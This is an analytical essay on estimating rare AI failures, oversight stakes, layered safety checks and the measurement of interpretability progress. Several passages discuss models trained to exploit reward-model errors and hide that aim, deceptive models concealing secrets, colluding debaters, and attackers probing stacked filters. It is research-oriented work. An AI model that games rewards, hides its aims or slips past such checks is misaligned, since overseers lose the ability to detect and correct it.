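With $q = 1$, $R_q$ is the average loss. A higher $q$ gives more weight to the largest losses, and as $q$ grows without limit, $R_q$ approaches the worst-case loss. Suppose a classifier's loss is 1 for one change in a million and 0 for all the others. Then for this same classifier, $R_q$ is 0.000001 at $q = 1$, 0.001 at $q = 2$, 0.1 at $q = 6$ and 0.87 at $q = 100$.

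Rice and colleagues think people probably want something between the average and the worst case. The worst-case risk can depend entirely on changes so rare that they will never occur, while the average can hide a small region of high loss that people will run into. But the middle of the scale is harder to measure than the average, because at high $q$ the result depends on a few large losses that random sampling tends to miss.

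An intermediate standard that is easier to interpret comes from Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They count a photograph as a failure only if more than a share $\tau$ of the allowed changes fool the classifier $h$, so the quantity to minimise is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big] > \tau\Big]$$

At $\tau = 0$ this is almost the worst-case criterion. At $\tau = 0.01$, a photograph counts as a success even if one change in a million makes the classifier get it wrong. For some kinds of classifier, learning to resist every change can take an arbitrarily large amount of data, but Robey and colleagues proved that learning to resist most changes takes no more data than ordinary learning. In the high-dimensional settings they analysed, it also doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, their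 method beat all the alternatives by six percentage points when the classifier had to resist 99% of changes, and it needed much less computation than adversarial training. These results support the view that a small minority of changes causes much of the difficulty.

A chatbot's users don't start from an original input and make small changes to it, so a more natural measure is how often ordinary use leads to a bad output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) writes this tail probability as

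$$p = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output on the input $x$, and $C$ is 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other. Formally, $p$ is an average over the inputs that occur. But if a single failure would be a disaster, $p$ has to be so small that the average-case criterion becomes nearly as demanding as the worst-case one.

### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

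If a model fails with probability $p$ on each use, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent uses is $1-(1-p)^n$. A model that fails on one input in a million therefore has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million ordinary uses, but a test on 1,000 inputs has only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Deployed language models answer billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At a billion queries a day, this failure would occur about a thousand times daily.

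Ruling out rare failures by random testing takes many trials. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that a tester needs at least $1/\varepsilon$ trials to be confident that the failure rate is below $\varepsilon$, and even that many doesn't give much confidence. A system that fails once in a million trials on average has a 37% chance of passing a million trials without a failure, and it takes three million to bring this down to 5%. If a car company decides that one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of good driving, it has to test-drive at least 100 million miles to justify selling the car.

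A directed search can be much faster than random testing. Uesato and colleagues tested programs that controlled a simulated racing car and a simulated human body. A finished program rarely fails, which leaves little to guide a search, so the researchers trained a failure predictor on records from earlier in training, when the programs crashed or fell more often. They then drew many starting positions, ran the finished program from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until it failed. Finding a crash took a median of 5 attempts, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and finding a fall took a median of 33, compared with 110,000. The method works only if the finished program fails in ways related to its earlier failures.

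Researchers can also use the same search to estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. If the search makes a situation ten times as common in testing as in ordinary use, they count each failure there as a tenth of a failure. So they can search for failures as an attacker would and still judge the method by its average-case performance.

Ordinary tests can also fail to separate a better system from a worse one. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research built a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. On ordinary test data it missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, while also blocking about a quarter of the harmless continuations. After three rounds of adversarial training, it still missed 2 of 2,447. But people with a tool that suggested word substitutions now needed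 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13. The training had made the classifier harder to fool, but the ordinary test didn't show this improvement. Nor did the excellent score on that test mean the filter was secure, since someone who wanted to get an injury past it could still do so fairly quickly.

Jones and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures without finding them first. A query that gets a refusal every time in a small test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They measured this probability for each test query and looked at how the highest values grew as they added queries. If $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ is a query's score and $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$ roughly

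$$\log\tfrac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their test sizes, 72% did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes approach after a refusal.

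Access to a model's internals might extend such estimates to failures too rare to sample. If a thousand tests produce no failure, the observed rate is zero whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break the rare event into a series of more common ones. They set a threshold partway to the bad output that a fixed share of activations pass, generate new activations similar to those that passed, and repeat with a higher threshold. Nine thresholds that each let through 10% correspond to a probability of $10^{-9}$. So far they have done this only for models with one to four layers, and only to estimate how often the model's next token is a particular one. The estimates also depend on a simplified description of which activations are typical. No method was best for every purpose. One that tended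 to overestimate did better when missing a danger was the worse mistake, while Parulekar and Liu's method often did better when both kinds of error mattered equally.

### An adversary where nobody is attacking

Carlini argues in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that it is worth imagining an attacker even when there isn't one, because the attacker's success is a good estimate of the worst case. If someone trying to make a model fail can't do it, the model won't fail by chance either. For example, he argues that if someone deliberately tries to train a model to deceive its users and fails, there is little reason to worry that a model will learn to do so by accident.

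In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails once in a billion random tests. A million such tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but an adversary may be able to.

The argument depends on how good the adversary is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats a test with any fixed attack as a proxy for the true worst case. Such a test is informative only if the attack would find adversarial examples where they exist, and the available automated attacks on language models miss much of what people find. The adversary must also be able to produce everything that chance or training could. Someone who spends two days trying to make a model deceptive explores far less than a long training run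 will, so if they fail, that is only modest evidence that training won't make the model deceptive.

A successful attack also doesn't show how common the failure is. Suppose one change in ten fools one classifier, and one change in a billion fools another. Both have the same worst-case risk. Replacing the first with the second makes accidental failures 100 million times rarer, but may not improve the score on a worst-case benchmark. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) similarly argues that adversarial robustness isn't necessarily a valid measure of how well a classifier handles changes that occur by chance.

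An adversary is therefore most useful for finding failures and for testing claims that there are none, but it can be too strict as a measure of general progress. Robustness researchers used it with good reason, since many expected real attackers. However, the slow progress they recorded is a poor guide to progress in fields that only need to make failures rare.

### What different uses require

The uses of interpretability and oversight differ in how much harm a single mistake does.

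| Use | What success requires | Result of one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a behaviour | Explanations that are usually right | A wrong explanation, which a further experiment may expose |
| Finding a hidden flaw | One confirmed case | The auditor has to try again |
| Supervising correctable work | Few mistakes on average | A loss that retraining can stop from recurring |
| Approving irreversible actions | No serious mistake in all the actions taken | Permanent harm |
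| Declaring a model safe | A true claim about every relevant input | The claim is false |

An auditor looking for a flaw can succeed with a tool that usually fails, because a failed attempt takes only time and doesn't undo an earlier success. The automated auditor found Claude Haiku 3.5's hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, it would have a 92% to 96% chance of finding the aim at least once in 20 attempts. They probably aren't fully independent, since some flaws may leave no trace that the tool can detect.

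A clean result is much harder to interpret. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and an audit catches 90% of such flaws without raising false alarms. A model that passes still has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. That ninefold reduction is well worth having, but most industries would not accept a 1% chance of catastrophe. An audit that caught 99.9% of flaws would reduce the chance to about one in 9,000.

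The dispute about how far interpretability can go is largely about this last kind of claim. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the hopeful case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI, a checkup with a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and he said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His evidence was the speed of recent progress. Researchers had gone from finding a few readable neurons to finding more than 30 million features in one commercial model. They had also begun to trace how features combine. For example, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and the two lead the model to "Austin". In one exercise, a team at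 Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

In May 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability will not provide highly reliable safeguards for systems much more capable than people, a position he had once rejected. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He acknowledged that a model might learn to disguise its internal activity, but most of his reasons apply even to a model that hides nothing. Superposition can spread important features over many neurons, and the tools for separating them make errors and miss some features. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of odd heuristics and special cases alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guessed that an important ability such as deception would be in the cleaner part, but he couldn't be sure. To show that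 a network contains no mechanism for deception, researchers would also have to know how much of the network they need to understand, which might be 90% or 99.99%.

One possible reply is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, so the unexplained part could do no harm. This would work if "understood" meant people could follow everything in the part they kept. Current tools fall well short of that. Sparse autoencoders leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and a feature with a clear label may still carry information the label leaves out.

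Nanda and Amodei disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A method can detect most problems and still miss one in ten, and Amodei wrote that progress is not all-or-nothing. Nanda thought interpretability was worth investing in for the same reason, and he did not think tests of a model's outward behaviour could be highly reliable either. He made an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, whose effects he felt unable to predict.

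Amodei and Nanda do disagree about the strongest claims. Amodei suggested that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which would be a guarantee about every prompt anyone could write. Nothing he described came close to supporting that. By his own estimate, even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so 30 million features would be about 3% of them. Nanda's case is stronger here, and it doesn't need an analogy with robustness, because a worst-case claim about a network is hard to establish even when nobody is trying to defeat the method. But his argument gives no reason to expect slow progress in explaining behaviour or finding flaws, which make up much of interpretability research.

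### When overseers can correct their mistakes

For oversight, the corresponding distinction is between low and high stakes. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

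Suppose an AI system proposes a harmful action once in 10,000 times, and its overseer misses 1% of those. In a million actions, there will be about 100 harmful proposals, and on average one will get through. If the actions are edits to a document that people can reverse, this is a very good overseer. If a harmful action would destroy something irreplaceable, the same overseer leaves a 63% chance of disaster. (Training against the overseer could make both error rates worse.)

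Christiano states the low-stakes goal mathematically. A system makes $T$ decisions. Let $r$ be the most that any single decision can cost, assuming that the system decides well afterwards, and let $k$ be the number of decisions it makes before retraining can take account of a mistake. The goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as it should, to be at most about

$$r\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

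up to a constant factor. The shortfall per decision is then $rk/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as the system is used for longer. With $r = 1$, $k = 1$ and a constant factor of 1, the limit is 100 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 each, and 1,000 after a million, or 0.001 each. If $r$ is as large as everything people care about, the limit promises nothing.

The formula shows why low-stakes oversight can avoid the main difficulty of robustness. A defender of an image classifier has to prepare for inputs that have never occurred. In the low-stakes setting, the system may handle a new kind of input badly for a while, and then the developer retrains it on what happened. Because each mistake does little harm, the total harm stays small. The limit on total harm has been proved for a simple class of learning problems that doesn't include neural networks. Christiano expects networks to behave similarly but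 has no proof.

His argument also assumes that the overseer scores every decision correctly. If the overseer has a consistent blind spot, as the robot hand's trainers did, retraining reinforces the mistake, however low the stakes. For work whose quality nobody can judge, it seems premature to say, as one reader did in a comment on the essay, that existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes problem.

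Christiano points out that low stakes in this sense don't rule out serious harm. Even if every big change took thousands of small steps, a society could deteriorate through steps that people didn't understand well enough to object to. The setting also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control, because people could no longer correct a system that did.

Ziegler and colleagues define the goal in high-stakes settings as avoiding even one catastrophic failure while a system is in use. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophe if they look closely, but can't check every output. A company might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions afterwards. This is close to the robustness problem, because the trained system must behave correctly on inputs that nobody has checked.

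Developers can sometimes turn a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one. If an AI agent can delete files only by moving them to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, a wrong deletion is an inconvenience, but it may be permanent if the agent can also empty the folder. Robustness researchers had no such option on their benchmark, where every wrong label counts in full. A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and some actions can't be made reversible, such as giving a user instructions for a weapon.

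### Stacking imperfect checks

A common answer to the demand for high reliability is defence in depth, the use of several imperfect protections so that one can catch what another misses. Three checks that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and one in ten if they always fail together.

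Real checks are likely to be somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that a certain share of dangerous cases fools every check, and that the checks make independent mistakes on the others, with each still missing 10% overall. The joint miss rates are then:

| Cases that fool every check | Missed by all three checks | Missed by all ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
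| 2% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If all three checks miss the same 1% of cases, they fail ten times as often as the independent calculation suggests. Adding seven more checks that miss those same cases hardly helps.

Checks that consist of asking several language models for a verdict share a lot of mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli expressed the value of the panel as a number of independent votes:

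$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.18. Adding more similar judges would never raise it above about 2.6.

All nine judge models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges of the same quality. Some items are difficult for everyone, and people also disagreed about many of them, but Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the vote's actual and expected accuracy. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

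Choosing more varied judges may not fix this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family or prompt style did not explain the shared errors. Some variety is still better than none, because two judges that differed only in their random training seed had more strongly correlated errors (0.36 to 0.39) than different models had on average (0.24).

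Different kinds of checks are less likely to fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques by the conditions under which each might fail. Debate could fail if the two debaters colluded, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing it. Neither condition should affect representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations along directions associated with concepts such as honesty. A model that learned early in training to fake good behaviour might defeat representation engineering, but Dung and Mai expect a successful debate to expose it. These judgements are theoretical, and the one about debate is generous, because debate's formal guarantees hold only if the human judgements at the end are correct. Six of the seven techniques, including these two, share the weakness that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new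 situations.

Nanda likewise saw interpretability as one layer among several, useful even if it is less accurate than other checks, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose an overseer misses 10% of dangerous cases. If a second overseer also misses 10%, and the two share most of their mistakes, they might still miss 8% together. If the second check is instead an interpretability tool that misses half of all dangerous cases, but independently of the overseer, the two together miss only 5%. A tool far too weak to certify a model by itself can therefore add more than another good overseer.

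More layers also mean more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly block 5% of harmless actions, and any one of them can block an action, together they block 14%. The miss rates also apply only to cases that nobody has selected to get past the checks. If the three checks together miss 0.1% of harmful requests, an attacker who tries 3,000 different requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

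## Can interpretability researchers tell when they have made progress?

Interpretability researchers can tell whether a method works on a task with a known answer, such as finding a flaw that someone planted in a model. They can't yet measure how much of a model they understand, because they disagree about what to count. This limits how much anyone can rely on interpretability as one check among several. A tool that misses half of all dangerous cases may be worth adding, but only if someone can show that it misses half rather than nearly all.

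Robustness researchers had a clearer measure of progress than interpretability researchers. A claim of 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 specifies public images, agreed labels and a fixed limit on how much each image can be changed. Anyone who finds allowed changes that make the network misclassify half the images has refuted the claim, and Carlini thought two days were enough to settle whether such a claim was true.

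In October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the units he examined in a modern language model have one main job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both estimates could be right, because knowing a unit's main job is very different from knowing how billions of connections between units produce an answer. Researchers have no agreed test that would show either figure to be wrong.

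### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. In 2020, he, Chris Olah and others described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became a standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that seems to serve several unrelated functions. Superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons.

Cammarata, who now works at the start-up Goodfire, thinks this neuron detects a V shape. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Whether the neuron has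 one job or two then depends on how broadly a job can be described.

He thinks most other puzzling mixtures arise in a similar way, as a neuron expands to detect related patterns during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

His figures for language models come from three different counts:

| Share | Model | What Cammarata counted |
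|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that a short description explained well |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron "poles" with one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The first figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. The descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. In symbols, the usual form of this requirement is

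$$1-\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\hat a_t)^2}{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2} > 0.5$$

where $a_t$ is the neuron's activity on token $t$, $\bar a$ is its average activity, and $\hat a_t$ is the activity that someone would predict from the description alone. Cammarata calls this the project's most generous measure, but it is a demanding one. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages and steam engines in general. The description "the Titanic" gives its main job correctly, but if more than half of the variance comes from the weak responses, the neuron fails the test.

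The newer counts measure how many neurons have one main job. Cammarata says the result depends on how many weak responses the researcher includes and on what counts as "one thing". When he looked closely at some small samples and considered only strong responses, about 97% of the neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. He didn't think a single score was important, but he included one because early readers felt lost without a number.

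Counting poles rather than neurons also makes a difference. In modern language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each direction is a pole. A neuron that responds to one subject when its activation is positive and to an unrelated one when it is negative therefore counts as two poles that each respond to one subject.

Better tools also account for some of the increase. AI agents can now run experiments on a neuron instead of only reading a list of examples. Cammarata thinks faults in the newer tools can still make neurons look messier than they are. One tool considered only the preceding text, so it listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, which was often detecting that "boat" came next. In another model, a neuron responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali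 produced more words with "pr".

Nobody can tell how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from the new tools and how much from the new definition. Sampling error is a minor concern, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of about four percentage points either way. A fair comparison would apply the 2023 test to descriptions written with the 2026 tools, on the same 500 neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the jump from 1.7% to 90%, but calls the work a solid and meaningful contribution.

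### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*). He thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely and that several examples still looked polysemantic. This criticism is hard to answer with more examples, because someone who looks long enough can find a link between almost any two things. A description should predict new cases as well as cover the ones that suggested it. "V shape" does this if the neuron responds to an unfamiliar V-shaped object.

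Nanda's other objection would remain even if everyone agreed about what individual neurons do. According to the Hindustan Times article, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. An auditor with a complete dictionary of its neurons might still know very little about what the combinations do.

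Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question. He expects the work to become easier over time, because each explanation has to fit those of the neurons around it, like the answers in a crossword. On this view, understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part people worry about. He also raises the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels it highly speculative.

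Other researchers, using different measures, have found support for studying neurons directly. Interpretability researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they expected features to be a cleaner basis than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with those features.

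Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns who wrote one of the Gospels and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. From the activating texts alone, this neuron would seem to have two unrelated functions, even though it adds the same name in both cases. An automated description of when it activates didn't mention John.

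Neurons and directions may not even be the right things to count. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* argues that networks often do not represent the world as straight directions. In its example, a model tracks the position of a car on a hill. When researchers moved the model's activations in a straight line from one position to another, the output became garbled partway, or the car jumped to a different place. If a concept follows a curve through many neurons, counting single neurons or straight features may miss it.

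### Predictions in place of a count

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the technical paper that Cammarata promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and replaced the question "how many meanings does a neuron have?" with questions they could answer by experiment. They named three results that would have shown neurons to be the wrong unit to study: neurons rarely having an identifiable role, neurons responding strongly to things that no short description could cover, or descriptions being too vague to predict when a neuron responds.

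In the experiments, however, most neurons had a single role, or one role that affected the model much more than any other. An AI system given only a description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description identifies what the neuron responds to, because whoever wrote the description could not have copied that result from an existing example.

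In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Replacing the missing activity with activity predicted from the neuron's description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The test has a clear ground truth, which is what the real neuron does, and it gives more weight to errors that have a larger effect on the model's predictions.

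These results answer part of Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, because a vague description would have led to poor predictions. They don't rule out rare surprises, since the 73% applies to strong activity. The 95% is also less useful for searching ordinary text. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, and the description gives the right answer for 95% of the passages where it responds and 95% of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be real cases.

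Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A rare role hardly affects an average score, but it could be what an auditor is looking for. The tests also evaluate descriptions one neuron at a time, so they don't address Nanda's worry about combinations.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

Researchers who build sparse autoencoders have long been able to report how closely the autoencoder copies the model's activations and how few features it uses to do so. The first measure has an exact ground truth, the original activations, but both numbers are easy to misread.

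A common way to express the quality of the copy is to put it in place of the real activations and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The result is the share of the loss "recovered":

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{copy}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the ordinary model's loss, $L_{\text{copy}}$ is its loss when it runs on the copy, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when the activations are all set to zero. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, the autoencoder has recovered 95%. The score is that high only because the model performs so badly with all its activations at zero. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, objected to the measure for this reason in a discussion under Bushnaq (2024), *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*.

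Bushnaq preferred to ask how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss from scratch. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1.69 of the loss is unavoidable, and that the rest falls as training computation $C$ rises:

$$L(C) = 1.69 + 0.31\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.15}$$

The original model, trained with computation $C_0$, has a loss of 2.0. Training a model to a loss of 2.5 takes about 1/600 as much computation. On these assumptions, a model performs like a far weaker one when an autoencoder that recovers 95% of the loss is inserted into it. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of 2024 usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. The lost abilities may well be the sophisticated ones that auditors care about most.

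In a Goodfire experiment, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the model they studied, and the loss rose by 2.9%. By the same conversion, a rise from 2.0 to 2.058 on the illustrative curve corresponds to about a third of the original computation. This is much better than the autoencoder in the example, but most people would guess from "2.9%" that almost nothing had been lost.

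A sparse autoencoder could reproduce a network's activations perfectly without its features meaning anything. Researchers have trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and common automated scores often failed to distinguish the results from those for trained networks. Some of the apparent structure comes from the text fed into the network. Nanda wrote in reply to Bushnaq that researchers didn't know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality, though he guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite reproducing activations poorly.

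### Benchmarks with known answers

SAEBench, released by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues in 2025, adds tests of whether an autoencoder's features are useful. In one test, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it picks up gender along with profession. The tester then switches off the few features most connected with gender and checks whether the classifier does better on biographies where gender doesn't track profession. The label on each biography provides the ground truth.

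The main result was that autoencoders with better scores on the older measures, reconstruction and sparsity, did not reliably do better on the practical tests. One design reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but separated concepts better. A high score on the practical tests shows that an autoencoder separates concepts that people have already labeled. It gives little evidence about concepts that nobody thought to label, and the hope of finding those is a major reason to use a sparse autoencoder.

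The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also from 2025, tests whether a method can locate the part of a network that does a particular job. One of its tasks is addition. To add 27 and 15, a person carries a 1 from the units to the tens. If a method identifies part of the model's activations as storing the carried digit, the tester can replace that part with the corresponding part from a sum that has no carry, such as 21 + 13. If the method is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

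This is a much stronger test than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible. In the benchmark's comparisons, methods that learned where to look from labelled examples did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw activations. But the researcher has to suspect that the model carries digits when it adds before testing for it, and the model may also have a second way of adding that it uses on other sums. A good score confirms a hypothesis about one task but doesn't establish what else the network can do.

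The AxBench benchmark compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler methods. Even simple methods were better at changing a model's behaviour, and asking the model in a prompt worked best. For detecting whether a text involves a given concept, taking the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept worked better than a sparse autoencoder.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had a similar experience when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple probe on the model's activations outperformed probes that used sparse autoencoder features, including on kinds of requests absent from the training data. In March 2025 the team announced it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

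These comparisons have good ground truth because people can label the requests and texts in advance. They show that a company screening for a known danger should probably start with a probe, but they are weaker evidence about discovering problems nobody anticipated. A probe needs examples of what it should detect, and nobody would have trained one for the mistranslated training examples that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. A probe can also score well by detecting something that accompanies harmful intent, such as a rude tone, and researchers can't tell this from the score alone.

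### Models with planted flaws

Audits of deliberately flawed models come closest to the job people want interpretability tools to do. One team trains a flaw into a model and keeps the details secret, and other teams try to find it. The first team knows what it planted, so there is a definite right answer. The auditors also can't choose a task that suits their tools.

In the exercise that Amodei cited as grounds for optimism, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated found the hidden aim, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches through its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

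The fourth team lacked both the training data and the model's weights, so we can't tell which of them explains this apparent success for interpretability. The automated auditor's search for a similar aim in Claude Haiku 3.5 better isolates the tool's effect, because that auditor never had the training data and still did better with natural language autoencoders than with other tools.

A reliable score needs many such audits. Suppose auditors find half of all planted flaws without a certain tool and 70% with it. An experiment needs about 90 audits with the tool and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance threshold. The audits should cover different flaws, because 90 attempts to find the same flaw show only how well the tool works on that one. A robustness researcher can test a defence on 10,000 pictures in an afternoon, whereas each new flawed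 model takes time to design and train.

The largest uncertainty is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. Developers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model further on one narrow subject, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. A flaw that emerges gradually over a long training run may be mixed up with everything else the model has learned. Developers can also plant only the flaws they can imagine. Robustness benchmarks also differed from real attacks, but a network that fails on pixel changes of 8/255 is certainly not robust. Missing a planted flaw is less conclusive evidence against an interpretability tool, because the tool might still find a natural flaw that leaves different traces.

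Auditors also need to examine models without planted flaws. A team that knows every model it receives has a flaw can keep looking until it finds a plausible answer. Real auditors have to decide when to stop and what to conclude if they find nothing.

### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems that matter for the safety of current models. The team would judge progress using proxy tasks, which stand in for goals that it couldn't measure directly. It would also try simple methods first and use complicated ones only if they worked better.

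For example, researchers might want to find out what a deceptive model is hiding. Nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models with known secrets, so they test their methods on models trained to conceal a particular word and count how often each method names it. They learn quickly if a method fails, whereas someone building a theory of features may work for years before learning that the theory doesn't help.

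The main criticism is that researchers who optimise for a proxy can lose sight of the goal, just as training against an imperfect overseer can raise the score while quality falls. On the secret-word task, a method could collect a model's hints and guess which word fits them all. This could score well and might be useful in practice, but improving it wouldn't help with a model that never gives hints. If several teams competed on the task, the best score could keep rising while their ability to find unspoken secrets stayed the same.

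Researchers can reduce this risk by holding back some tasks until a method is finished, and by replacing a task once someone finds a shortcut. They can also check whether methods that do well on one proxy do well on others. If the ranking of methods changes completely from task to task, none of the tasks is likely to be a good guide to the real goal. Nothing available now, including these precautions, can establish that the proxies resemble a deceptive model that nobody has seen yet.

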